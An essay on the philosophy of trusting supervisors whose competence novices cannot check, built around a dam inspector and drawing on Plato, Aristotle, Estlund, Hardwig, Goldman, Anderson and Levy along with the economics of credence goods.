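# Trusting Supervisors Whose Competence Cannot Be Checked Directly

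## What it means to trust a supervisor you cannot check

A supervisor, in the broad sense, is a person, body or system that checks, approves or corrects what others do. Judges, safety inspectors and rulers are supervisors, and so are the AI systems that now check the work of other AI systems. People who are subject to a supervisor's verdicts, or rely on them, often cannot tell whether a verdict is right. They may still have to decide whether to trust the supervisor, and it is not obvious what could give them good reason to. The difficulty is mainly in judging the supervisor's competence, meaning its ability to reach right verdicts in a given field.

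The residents of a town below a dam rely on an inspector whose reports they cannot assess. Once a year the inspector walks along the top of the dam, reads the gauges that measure water pressure inside it, and files a report that either passes the dam or orders repairs. The residents are novices, meaning they lack the knowledge to judge directly whether the dam is safe. In an ordinary year the dam holds whether the inspector is good or bad, and a mistake would show only in a flood of a size that comes perhaps once in a century.

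### Competence, honesty and good will

The inspector could fail the town in several ways. The dam's owner might bribe him. He might care so little about the people downstream that he skips the cold, wet parts of the job. Or he might be honest and diligent but have poor judgement about dams.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) offers a way to distinguish these possibilities. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. It argues that trust depends on the other party's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, and on the truster's general readiness to trust. Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence within a specific domain. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles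 that the truster finds acceptable. Later researchers adopted the model, including Colquitt and Rodell, whose *Justice, Trust, and Trustworthiness* applied it to trust in supervisors.

Each property can vary independently of the others. Mayer and colleagues describe a well-meaning mentor who does not know who in the company should hear about what, and who can seriously damage the career he is trying to help. Ability is also limited to particular kinds of work. A firm may trust a gifted analyst with technical work but keep him away from an important customer. An honest inspector who has spent thirty years on concrete dams may still misread one made of packed earth.

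Because the model is about perceived properties, it explains whom people will trust but not whether that trust is justified. A confident, friendly inspector could seem to have all three properties and still approve a dam that is about to fail.

The philosopher Katherine Hawley thought honest failures of trustworthiness deserved more attention. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes the person who is too nice to refuse a request and so does slapdash work, and the person who overestimates his own skill. She suspects that many people are untrustworthy in these ways far more often than through deliberate dishonesty. She also describes an opposite vice, over-caution, in someone who hedges every promise and volunteers nothing for fear of being wrong. An over-cautious inspector would put so many reservations in his reports that even a flood could not show them to be wrong.

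That would not make him competent. Grundmann points out in *Experts* that a person who suspends judgement on nearly everything may hold very few false beliefs, yet nobody would call him an expert. Competence therefore requires a readiness to reach verdicts as well as a low rate of error in them. Grundmann also argues that an expert must be both better than most people in the field and good enough in absolute terms, since someone can beat a very ignorant majority and still be wrong more often than right. An inspector who knows more about dams than anyone else in town has met only the first, easier condition.

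### Trust, reliance and obedience

People rely on many things that they do not trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the examples of a chair and the weather, which can let a person down but which most philosophers would not say we trust. In the best-known account of the difference, Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), to trust someone is to depend on that person's good will. Kant's neighbours relied on his daily habits to set their clocks, and if he had overslept one morning, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. After a poisoning scare, shoppers who have lost trust may go on buying from the same store because they count on the security guards to frighten off poisoners. The dam town might likewise have no regard for the inspector's character but count on his fear of prosecution.

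Baier analyses trust as a three-place relation in which one person trusts another with something valued, and the other has discretion in how to look after it. Using that discretion well takes competence. Patients let the surgeon decide what will make them well, and householders let the plumber decide what repair is needed. If either bungles the job, he can present the outcome as the result of an honest, well-meant decision, keep the client's trust, and do more harm. The wider the discretion, the harder it is to tell when he has failed. A dam inspector has very wide discretion, because the job is to judge how much seepage is too much.

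Good will may not be central to trust. The inspector may never have met anyone in the town and has no particular feeling for its people. A University of St Andrews account of Hawley's work describes an alternative that suits him better, in which trusting someone to do something means believing that he has a commitment to do it and relying on him to follow through. The inspector made such a commitment when he took on his task. Someone who feels let down because a colleague did not remind her of a meeting is mistaken, since the colleague never took on that task.

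*Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023) reports that Hawley also doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance holds for groups. Many supervisors are groups, such as courts, agencies and boards. If Hawley was right, a town can rely on an inspectorate but cannot strictly trust it. This matters little for the question of competence, because the residents need correct verdicts, and most of what would justify expecting those from a person would also justify expecting them from an office.

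Obedience also differs from trust, but is easier for an observer to mistake for it. Suppose the inspector orders an evacuation and every household leaves. Some may have left because they believed him, and others because the police were at the door. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. This looks like trust, but the employee takes little risk. ELCA's *The Moral Weight of Trust* traces a related worry to a later article in which Baier complained that Christianity had fused trust in power with obedience to power. Compliance is therefore weak evidence that people trust their supervisor, and even weaker evidence that they should.

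Whether people should trust a supervisor depends on his trustworthiness, which the philosopher Onora O'Neill has long complained that public debate neglects in favour of trust. Her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said that they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Such figures record attitudes towards whole professions and do not show which doctor or journalist deserves belief. Trust is valuable to the person who gives it only when it is well placed, and people can err by trusting too much or too little. Professional investors gave billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents refused the MMR vaccine and exposed their children to measles.

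O'Neill says trust is hard to place well because untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy, or they would get nowhere. That is true of cheats, but a supervisor who is honest but incompetent is a worse problem in one respect. He believes his own reports and has nothing to hide, so examining his motives or his bank account will not expose him.

### What kind of good an inspection is

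Economists have described the same difficulty in markets. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods. A buyer can judge search goods by inspecting them before purchase, as with the style of a dress, but can judge experience goods, such as wine, only by using them. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which are services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them, typically repair work.

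Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, explain how a customer's ignorance can persist after the work is done. The owner of a broken car does not know what repair it needs. When it comes back running, he knows that the fault is gone, but he cannot tell whether the mechanic did the right repair or a far larger one, since a new engine would fix the car even if it needed only a small adjustment. Experts can exploit this ignorance by doing too much (overtreatment), doing too little (undertreatment), or charging for work they never did (overcharging).

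There is some evidence that experts exploit their clients' inability to judge their advice. In a Swiss study, the average person's chance of undergoing one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of a physician or a member of a physician's family. A US Department of Transportation survey estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. The Swiss comparison is only suggestive, since physicians' families may differ from other people in health or in their willingness to have surgery. Still, the difference is what we would expect if people who can judge a recommendation receive fewer bad ones.

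Dam inspection is a severe case of a credence good. The motorist at least finds out whether the car runs, but residents do not find out whether the dam is sound, because even an unsound dam holds until the flood comes. Passing a weak dam is undertreatment and ordering needless repairs is overtreatment, and residents cannot detect either in an ordinary year. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a market can keep experts honest under certain conditions, one of which is that customers can verify which treatment they received or that the law makes experts liable for supplying too little. Residents can perhaps verify that the inspector came. Liability deters him less when the flood that would expose him is likely to come after he has retired. However, Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, find no fraud-free equilibrium in their model, where customers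 cannot assess the service before or after buying it.

This literature is mostly about honesty, however. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note in a footnote that experts may also differ in their ability to diagnose, and that only the experts themselves may know how able they are, but they set the matter aside as less specific to such markets. For the dam town, the inspector's ability to diagnose is the larger part of the problem. Rules that remove his reason to lie do not improve his judgement, and he may not know how good it is.

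### Why a supervisor is harder to judge than an adviser

Doctors and mechanics mostly give advice, which their clients can turn down. *The Problem of Trust*, a philosophical essay, gives the example of a car owner who shows trust by not asking for a second quote when a mechanic says the car needs a lot of work. The example works because the owner could have asked for one. But the dam town has only one inspector, appointed by the state, and his order binds the town whatever its residents think of it.

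A supervisor's power also affects what people can learn about him. Mayer and colleagues mention the superior who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Because his reaction is predictable, nobody brings him any. The engineers who run the dam may know that the inspector misread a gauge last spring, but if he also decides whether they keep their licences, they have good reason to say nothing. The people best able to judge him then become the least likely to speak. Unlike an adviser, who loses clients if he is often wrong, a supervisor may keep hearing that he is right despite his mistakes.

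The inspector's successes are also hard to see. A sick person gets better when a surgeon succeeds, but when the inspector succeeds, the dam does not burst, and in most years it would not have burst under any inspector. O'Neill observes that commentators seize on examples of untrustworthy conduct and seldom mention trustworthy conduct, which they take to be normal and not worth recording. The inspector's good work is even harder to record because there may be no event to report. It consists mostly of preventing harms, and the town cannot tell the harms he prevented from those that would not have happened anyway.

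His refusals are even harder to judge. If he orders the owner to keep the reservoir half empty all winter, the farmers lose their water for the spring, and nobody will fill it to see whether he was right. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (Emons, 1997) gives the similar example of brake shoes that a mechanic replaces too early, which work just as well as if the old ones had been faulty. Nor does a later failure prove that an approval was wrong. A tooth may start to hurt although it was sound at the last check-up, and a dam may give way in an extreme flood although the inspector was careful. But because wrong approvals can come to light and wrong refusals almost never do, an inspector who thinks about his reputation will lean towards refusing. This adds an incentive to the over-caution that Hawley describes.

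### Judging the judge

The residents cannot tell whether the dam is safe, but they might be able to tell whether the inspector is the sort of person who gets such questions right. This would be a second-order judgement, which is about who is reliable on a question rather than about the question itself. People make such judgements constantly. O'Neill gives the example of a shopper who knows little about computers and relies on the specification, the brand and the guarantee. O'Neill also describes audit as a source of "second order information" about how well others do their work. The most discussed version is the philosopher Alvin Goldman's problem of the novice who must choose between experts who disagree.

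Second-order judgements can fail in their own ways. O'Neill rejects the easiest method, asking whom other people trust, because fifty thousand buyers of a biscuit can be wrong. Grundmann distinguishes reputation from expertise, since charlatans can be well regarded and geniuses can go unrecognised. Sometimes nobody in a field has the expertise it claims. Franz Gall was a leading phrenologist, but nobody can read a personality from the shape of a skull, so he was never an expert on personality, however he compared with his colleagues. A novice would have gained nothing by carefully choosing a phrenologist according to professional standing.

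People disagree about how far second-order judgement can reach. The most pessimistic view is that novices cannot recognise competence, because recognising it takes competence. Others reply that novices can infer it from outward signs, such as credentials, the agreement of other experts and the way a person argues. A third view puts little weight on these signs and holds that anyone who keeps a record of results can recognise competence over time. Defenders of institutions think that individual novices need not judge competence at all, provided that courts, licensing boards and professional bodies can vouch for the people they admit. Some political philosophers hold that even if everyone could see who was most competent, it would not follow that this person had any right to command.

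## The argument that only the competent can recognise competence

The most pessimistic view of the dam town's problem appears in Plato's *Charmides* (fourth century BC; W.R.M. Lamb's translation, 1927), where Socrates argues that only a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. If he is right, and the same holds for dams, the residents could judge their inspector only by becoming dam engineers themselves.

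### Testing a doctor without knowing medicine

Socrates and Critias, an Athenian aristocrat, are trying to define temperance, a Greek virtue that covers self-control and soundness of mind. Critias proposes that it is a "science of science", a knowledge whose only subject is knowledge itself. He thinks that whoever had it would know what he himself does and does not know, and could examine other people's knowledge in any field without having to learn medicine, building or any other trade.

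Socrates doubts that such knowledge is possible, but he grants it for the sake of argument and asks what someone who had it could do with it. At most, that person could tell that one thing is knowledge and another is not. People know about health through medicine and about houses through building. Someone who knew only about knowledge might therefore be able to tell that another person knows something, but not what that person knows.

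Socrates then imagines this man trying to find out whether someone who claims to be a doctor really is one. Discussing the nature of knowledge with the claimant would not help, because a doctor's subject is health and disease. The man has to consider actual cases of illness, and ask whether what the claimant says about them is true and whether what he does about them is right. He cannot answer either question without knowing medicine, so he cannot tell a doctor from a fraud, or from someone who sincerely but wrongly believes he is a doctor. In general, craftsmen can recognise only others who practise the same craft.

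This conclusion rules out the household or city governed by temperate people that Critias and Socrates had imagined. Its rulers would find people who understood the work they themselves did not, and hand it over to them. They would let their subjects do only what they could do well. Socrates later describes this city as a dream in which no false pilot, doctor or general goes undetected. Its people are healthier than before and safer at sea and in war, and their clothes and shoes are well made. This all depends on rulers who can pick out experts in fields other than their own. Without that ability, the rulers would have to master every trade or appoint people blindly. The officials who appointed the dam inspector would be in the same position, unless they were dam engineers.

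Socrates concedes only that someone who understood knowledge in general and had also learned medicine might examine other doctors more reliably than an ordinary doctor could. This does not help a novice, who has not learned medicine.

Plato has Socrates raise a second objection, which would apply even if the rulers could identify every expert. In the dream city, medicine would produce health and pilots would prevent deaths at sea. But Socrates argues that people would not live well unless someone also knew good and evil, because otherwise nobody could ensure that the skilled work did any good. Finding people who can do a job is thus a different problem from knowing which jobs are worth doing.

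The dialogue does not present any of this as settled. Socrates ends by calling himself a poor inquirer and suspects that the search has gone wrong somewhere. One weak point is the claim that an examiner without medical knowledge can learn nothing from a doctor's answers. The examiner can at least notice when the answers contradict each other, which is how Socrates famously exposed people on subjects where he claimed no knowledge. This method can expose a careless pretender, but it cannot confirm that someone is a doctor, because a charlatan's theory may also be consistent.

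The argument is also weak in claiming that only a doctor can judge whether a treatment was right. A patient whose broken leg has healed knows something about the skill of the person who set it, even though he could not have set it himself. Most replies to Plato depend on whether such evidence is good enough, which varies with the task.

### Who will know the knowers?

David Estlund, in *Making truth safe for democracy* (1993), used the same difficulty to object to political rule by the wise. The case for such rule starts from the claims that statements about what a society ought to do can be true or false, that relatively few people know these truths significantly better than everyone else, and that their knowledge is a strong moral reason for them to hold power.

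Democrats have often attacked the first two claims by denying that there are political truths or that anyone knows them. Estlund thinks both denials are too controversial to support the case for democracy. He finds it hard to deny that some people have more political wisdom than others, and he points out that believers in human equality have often accepted this. *The Federalist*, for example, defended long terms for senior judges partly by arguing that few people have both the necessary knowledge and integrity.

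He therefore grants that the wise exist and asks, "Who will know the knowers?" Anyone who wants to put rule by the wise into practice needs a fourth claim, which Estlund calls the Second-Order Epistemic Tenet. It holds that enough of the people who lack the knowledge can identify those who have it, both to put them in power and to make their power legitimate. He regards this as the weakest part of the case. Spelled out, his argument against it runs as follows:

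1. Non-knowers have good reason to defer to someone as a knower only if they can confirm that he knows.
2. They can confirm this only by comparing what he says with the truth.
3. To make the comparison, they must know the same truth by independent means.
4. People who already know it by independent means have no use for his expertise.
5. Therefore, those who need a knower cannot confirm that he is one, and those who can confirm it do not need him.

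Estlund considers the suggestion that people could judge competence by education or experience. He replies that equally educated and experienced people still disagree, and that the visible differences between them usually give too little evidence of who is more reliable. Goldman and others think novices can learn more than this from outward signs, and experimenters have studied how well unskilled people recognise skill. Estlund's objection requires only that outsiders often cannot tell which people have gained good judgement from their education and experience, not that education and experience are worthless.

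Estlund defends only a weaker version of the conclusion, that some people may recognise the knower but other reasonable people will not. Most people think it is difficult, but not futile, to work out who is wiser about politics, and he does not want his case to depend on their all being wrong. The weaker claim is enough for his purpose because he also holds that rulers owe reasonable people a justification they can accept, a moral premise that needs its own defence.

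The weaker claim also creates a practical problem. The wise usually need wide support to gain power and to keep using it. They could use force or lies instead, but then their subjects would be obeying them without having recognised their wisdom. Estlund contrasts this argument with that of Thomas Hobbes, who took people's failure to agree on who is wise as evidence that nobody is much wiser than anyone else. Hobbes's conclusion does not follow, because the dam inspector might be the best in the country even if the residents never agree about him.

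For a supervisor, the five-step argument is the one to test, because it would rule out any well-founded trust. Its weak steps are the claims that only people with the same knowledge can confirm that someone has it, and that anyone who can confirm it no longer needs that person.

### The person who lives in the house

Aristotle stated the argument fairly in *Politics*. If only a physician can judge whether a patient has been treated well, then physicians should answer to other physicians. Likewise, people who know geometry should choose a geometer, and people who can steer should choose a pilot. It would follow that ordinary citizens should neither elect officials nor call them to account. Aristotle wanted to resist this conclusion, at least for some peoples. He noted that the lawgiver Solon had given citizens both powers but had not let them hold office individually.

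One of his replies is that an art has more than one kind of competent judge. In medicine, we accept the judgement of intelligent people who have studied the subject, as well as that of ordinary practitioners and masters. This weakens Plato's conclusion but does not refute it. A retired engineering teacher in the dam town might be able to judge the inspector even if she had never inspected a dam, but most of her neighbours have not studied the subject as she has.

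A bolder reply is that in some arts the maker is not the best judge of the product. A householder judges a house better than its builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook. The householder can tell that the roof leaks without knowing how to lay one, and that is enough to show whether the builder did his job. This is a counterexample to the claim that people can confirm a skill only by having the same knowledge.

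However, users can judge only the qualities that show in ordinary use. A householder learns within a winter whether the roof leaks, but she may live there for forty years without learning whether the beams would survive an earthquake. The pilot is a good judge of rudders because he turns one all day and feels the ship respond. The residents below the dam also use it, in a sense, but they learn nothing about its soundness from ordinary use. Aristotle made his claim only about some arts, and dam inspection is probably not one of them.

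He also argued that ordinary people may judge better together than a few experts do, just as a feast to which many contribute can be better than a dinner that one person pays for. Estlund examines a related mathematical result, Condorcet's jury theorem. If many people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each is slightly more likely than not to be right, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its advantage grows with the size of the group. If each voter is right 51% of the time, a majority of 1,000 voters is right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,000 about 98% of the time.

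But if each of the 10,000 is right only 49% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. People can easily do worse than a coin toss when they share a misleading rule of thumb, such as the belief that a dam that has stood for sixty years must be safe. Estlund objects that nobody can publicly establish whether voters are right more or less than half the time without already having the right answers. If the town voted on the inspector's competence, residents would still need some way of knowing whether their collective judgement was any good.

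### Checking without being able to do the work

A householder who is locked out may not know how to pick a lock, but she can see whether the locksmith has opened the door. Similarly, finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to give 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone who can multiply can confirm in a minute that 83 and 97 work. A reader can also often follow every step of a proof that she could never have invented.

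These cases undermine the claim that people who can confirm an answer do not need the expert. The person who multiplies 83 by 97 can check the answer, but she needed someone else to find it.

The asymmetry has limits, though. Checking also takes some competence, and only a handful of specialists may be able to follow a long proof in a narrow field. More importantly for supervision, it is often much easier to check that something is present than that it is absent, and many of a supervisor's most important verdicts are that no problem exists. If the inspector reports a crack near the spillway, the residents can go and look at it, but if he reports that the dam has no dangerous cracks, someone with at least comparable skill would have to repeat the inspection to confirm it.

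### The car that runs

Estlund raises the most natural objection to his own argument. If one mechanic gets a car running smoothly and another has tried and failed, the owner has good reason to think the first is more skilled, even if she knows nothing about engines. She still needs him, because knowing that he fixed the last fault does not tell her how to fix the next one. The five-step argument conflates these two kinds of knowledge. People may know enough to judge an expert's past answers and still need him for new questions.

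A car that runs after a repair gives its owner good evidence that the mechanic is competent, but it does not rule out the overtreatment, or unnecessary repairs, that Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe.

Estlund accepts the mechanic example but denies that it carries over to politics. The example works because everyone knows in advance that it is better for a car to run smoothly. Politicians also have skills that anyone can observe, such as lowering taxes, building friendly relations with a foreign rival, or securing harsher punishments for criminals. But political wisdom includes knowing which of these things to do and when, and people disagree about that. A voter who thinks taxes should rise will not count a skilful tax cut as a success. Without an agreed measure of success, a politician's results cannot show everyone that he is wise.

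This is close to what Socrates said about the dream city, where skilled work did people no good unless someone knew what was worth doing. Socrates concluded that the rulers would need a further kind of knowledge, and Estlund argues that they could not prove to everyone that they had it.

The reply is strongest for the large political questions Estlund intended it for, and weaker for narrower ones. Almost everyone wants the drains to work and the harvest to last the winter, so if a government repeatedly fails at such things, its critics have evidence that its supporters should accept. But even when people agree about goals, results can be uninformative because their cause may be hard to establish. A harvest, for example, can fail under a good government.

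### Which supervisors escape the argument

The replies suggest a test for any supervisory task. People must first agree on what the supervisor is supposed to achieve. Novices can then recognise competence directly if they can see the results of his verdicts or easily check the verdicts themselves. The owner of the running car saw the result, although she could not have checked the mechanic's reasoning. Someone who checks a multiplication does not have to wait for any later event.

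An official who tests shopkeepers' scales passes easily, because everyone wants the scales to be accurate and a suspicious customer can put a known weight on the pan. A clerk who checks invoices for arithmetic errors also passes, because others can redo the sums. A judge who sentences offenders does not pass, at least in hard cases. People disagree about whether a sentence should mainly punish, deter or reform, so even a complete record of what happened to the offenders would not settle whether the judge had sentenced them well. A ruler who sets the aims of a whole society is in an even worse position, for the reason Estlund gives.

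The dam inspector does better than the judge on goals. Nobody in the town wants the dam to burst, although the farmers and the people living beside the river may disagree about how much stored water to give up for a little more safety. He does badly on the other two counts. His approvals have no visible result in an ordinary year, and only another dam engineer can check one properly. The residents can confirm some of what he reports, such as a wet patch on the downstream face or a gauge reading, which would help them catch an inspector who never visited or who invented his figures. They still couldn't tell whether he was right that the seepage was harmless, which is the judgement they depend on most.

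So Plato's argument holds for the inspector's most important verdicts, if it is about judging those verdicts directly. The five-step argument also assumes that the only way to find out whether someone knows is to compare what he says with the truth. That assumption is false if novices can find reliable evidence of competence without judging the verdicts.

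## The case for judging by outward signs

Residents who cannot judge the dam inspector's verdicts can still look up his licence, find out who pays him and ask whether other engineers agree with him. Philosophers disagree about whether these signs can give a novice good reason to trust an expert.

### Deferring to reasons one cannot assess

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) imagines a layman who believes something because an expert does. The layman has not done the research behind the belief and may lack the talent to do it. He cannot assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig, a philosopher, offers himself as an example. He believes relativity physics is correct, but his struggles with freshman calculus suggest he could never grasp the evidence for it.

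Hardwig thinks a layman can rationally believe a claim without having the evidence for it, because he can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. These reasons are unusual because they don't support the claim itself. For example, the case for relativity gets no stronger when a layman learns that physicists have evidence for it. But if only first-hand evidence could make a belief rational, people's beliefs would become less rational as their culture learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of what was known. Hardwig finds this absurd and concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself.

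Hardwig is less hopeful about a layman's ability to tell who the experts are. A patient might expose an obvious quack by asking the right questions, but otherwise Hardwig largely agrees with Socrates that judging a doctor takes medical knowledge. The patient can ask other doctors, but then he relies on them as well. Hardwig leaves open what a patient should do when his doctors disagree, insisting only that he should not make his own diagnosis. In a later paper (1991), Hardwig describes trust in experts as at least partly blind.

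### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, reads Hardwig's word "blind" as implying that laypeople cannot be rationally justified in trusting experts, a bleaker view than the one in Hardwig's 1985 paper. Goldman asks whether a novice, while remaining a novice, can justifiably trust one expert more than a rival who disagrees. He compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but she can learn whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

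Suppose the inspector passes the dam, but an engineer from the next valley says the seepage is washing soil out of it. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help the residents choose between them.

The residents could listen to the two engineers argue. Most of the important premises would be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't know whether they are true. But even if the residents can't judge how good the replies are, they might notice that the visitor answers every point the inspector makes, while he never answers hers. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that she knows more, because greater knowledge would explain it. He puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce those too.

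They could also ask other engineers. Counting who sides with whom is much easier than finding out how each engineer formed an opinion.

Licences, degrees and professional ratings are even easier to look up. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and accepted the basic claims that the examiners believe in. A licence is therefore weak evidence of competence if the whole profession is mistaken. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the real expertise of mental health professionals was very doubtful even though their field valued credentials highly.

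An expert's interests and biases are often among the easiest things for a novice to discover. In a 1999 study that Goldman describes, researchers compared published reports on new cancer drugs by who had funded the research. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole difference, since companies may prefer to sponsor studies of their most promising drugs, but the difference is large enough to make funding worth asking about. Dam residents could find out whether the owner pays the inspector. They would learn more about the inspector's honesty than about his competence, although Goldman notes that interests can also distort sincere opinions. They would find it much harder to detect a bias that the whole profession shares.

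Goldman thinks that track records may be the best source of evidence. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there that day will be able to see whether it happens. However, a juror cannot collect the expert witnesses' past predictions, and the dam town has had no great flood to test the inspector's approvals.

### What agreement is worth

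Suppose the town hires three inspectors, each of whom is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the second and third copy the first, all three will be wrong in 10% of cases. Either way, the residents receive a unanimous report with three signatures.

Goldman uses probability theory to work out when an additional opinion should count. Imagine an inspector who approves 90% of sound dams and 10% of unsound ones. His approval is nine times as likely if the dam is sound, so residents who began with even odds should move to nine to one, or a 90% chance that it is sound. If a second inspector also approves, they should multiply those odds by this ratio:

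P(second approves, given that the first approves and the dam is sound) ÷ P(second approves, given that the first approves and the dam is unsound)

For an independent inspector with the same error rate, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. Two such approvals bring the odds to 81 to one, and three bring them to 729 to one, a probability of about 99.9%. Someone who always copies the first inspector will approve whether or not the dam is sound, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at nine to one.

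A second opinion supports the first only if it is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If the two probabilities are equal, it adds nothing, whatever their size. A second inspector who refused, at random, to sign a fifth of the first one's approvals would look more independent than one who copied them all. But her signature would still be worthless as evidence, because she would be equally likely to sign a correct approval and a mistaken one (0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1).

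She can meet this condition without working separately. Suppose she reads the first inspector's report, looks for mistakes, and endorses 95% of his correct approvals but only half of his mistaken ones. The ratio is then 1.9, and her signature raises the probability that the dam is sound from 90% to about 94%. An independent inspection would raise it more. Goldman likewise counts an expert who has looked for flaws in a colleague's reasoning as partly independent of that colleague.

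It follows that a minority can deserve more trust than a majority. If ten engineers approve the dam because they all follow the same teacher, they count as one opinion. Three independent engineers who reject it would outweigh them by 81 to one, assuming the original opinions are all equally reliable. Goldman makes a similar point about a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes, and about a rumour that a fourth person repeats. He would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on their movement's leaders.

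Condorcet's jury theorem also assumes that voters judge independently. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices may assume independence unless they have evidence against it. Goldman disagrees, because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other. For example, three dam inspectors may have learned the same faulty formula from one textbook, and AI models trained on similar data may share errors. But Goldman thinks novices may sometimes presume that scientists are partly independent, because scientists habitually criticise each other.

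He concludes that novices are often in a daunting position but can sometimes have good reason to trust one expert over another without sharing either expert's reasons. That would be enough to refute the five-step argument against knowing the knowers.

### Anderson's web search

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that a democracy can responsibly base its policies on science that most citizens do not understand, as long as they can tell which scientists to trust. Her criteria are meant for someone with a high school education who can use the web, and she wants the necessary information to appear in the first few results of a simple search or be prominently linked from them.

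To judge expertise, the citizen ranks people from lowest to highest as laypeople, those with a general science degree, scientists from other fields, active researchers, and leaders of the field. Publications, citations, grants and prizes show who belongs near the top, and the testimony of those people should carry much more weight.

Honesty is harder to establish directly, so Anderson looks for reasons to doubt it, such as conflicts of interest, past fraud, selective use of data and repeated misrepresentation of opponents.

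She also asks whether experts are epistemically responsible, meaning that they answer to others who investigate the subject. Experts do badly on this test if they avoid peer review, announce findings to the press before showing them to colleagues, or keep repeating a claim that others have publicly refuted without replying to them. Anderson imagines a critic of evolution who says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the critic repeats that there are none. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that he has not replied. If he had said that two of the animals were reptiles, he would have been wrong, but he would at least have replied.

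Finally, the citizen checks whether the trustworthy experts agree, using literature reviews, expert surveys and statements by scientific academies. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until there is a consensus and then to accept it, even if a few scientists dissent.

She tried the method on climate change, starting from the Wikipedia article on global warming. Its links led her to a review in which 75% of the papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming and none rejected it. She also found a survey in which 97% of climatologists actively publishing on climate change agreed that human activity contributed significantly to warming. Then she looked into a petition against the consensus that had more than 31,000 signatures. When *Scientific American* sampled 30 signatories who claimed doctorates in climate science, it found only one active researcher.

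This is good evidence that the information was easy to find, but weaker evidence that ordinary people could use it. Anderson did the search herself, and as a professional philosopher she already knew what peer review is and why a long list of signatures may mean little. Climate change is also an unusually favourable case, because thousands of scientists work on it and others have surveyed their opinions, whereas nobody surveys experts about a single dam. Residents could use Anderson's criteria to find out whether engineers accept the inspector's method of measuring seepage, but not whether he applied it well last spring.

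Anderson herself reports that public opinion was moving away from the scientists. Between 2006 and 2010, the share of Americans who believed that most scientists thought global warming was occurring fell from 65% to 50%. She argues that people can judge experts but are often not inclined to, and she blames misleading news coverage, political segregation and a tendency to judge experts by whether their claims suit one's values.

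Anderson describes an experiment by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues that illustrates this last tendency. Participants saw photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed authors on climate science. When the author said that warming posed a high risk, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the author said the risk was low, the figures were 51% and 86%. The two groups reached different judgements even though both could see the credentials.

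### Levy's objection

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) accepts that reliable experts tend to have the features that Goldman and Anderson describe, and that people already look for them. But he argues that willingness to use these criteria is not enough, because novices who really do not know whom to trust cannot apply them well without the expertise they lack.

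A listener who follows the advice to see who argues better may be misled by a well-prepared industry spokesman, who can give fluent, superficially convincing replies to every objection. Levy expects such a spokesman to outshine a genuine expert who is not also a skilled debater. To discount the spokesman's fluency, the listener would have to judge the content of his replies. Anderson's test identifies people who merely repeat themselves, but a professional would never do that.

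Agreement among experts is a harder sign to judge. Levy grants that a consensus is good evidence if the experts are suitably independent, but dissenters can deny that they are, as opponents of climate science often do when they attribute the consensus to groupthink. The novice cannot answer them by checking whether scientists rely on each other, because all scientists do. Members of a laboratory depend on colleagues' measurements that they could not repeat, and a biologist accepts parts of evolutionary theory on trust. Some of this dependence is necessary, and the right amount differs between fields and even between branches of one field, so only someone who knows a field well can tell whether its members defer to each other too much.

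Citation counts do not avoid the problem, because dissenters can say that journals exclude them unfairly. Anyone who looks for a better judge of experts must then work out how to recognise that judge.

The same difficulty affects interests and credentials. Climate scientists depend on grants and care about prestige, so their opponents can accuse them of bias too. Levy thinks one side is more compromised than the other, but that it takes expertise to see why. The tobacco industry funded much research into real but very rare causes of lung cancer, partly to cultivate friendly experts. A novice who saw only the findings might not notice anything wrong. Credentials fail to settle many lasting disputes because both sides have them. Frederick Seitz, for example, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported the opponents of mainstream science.

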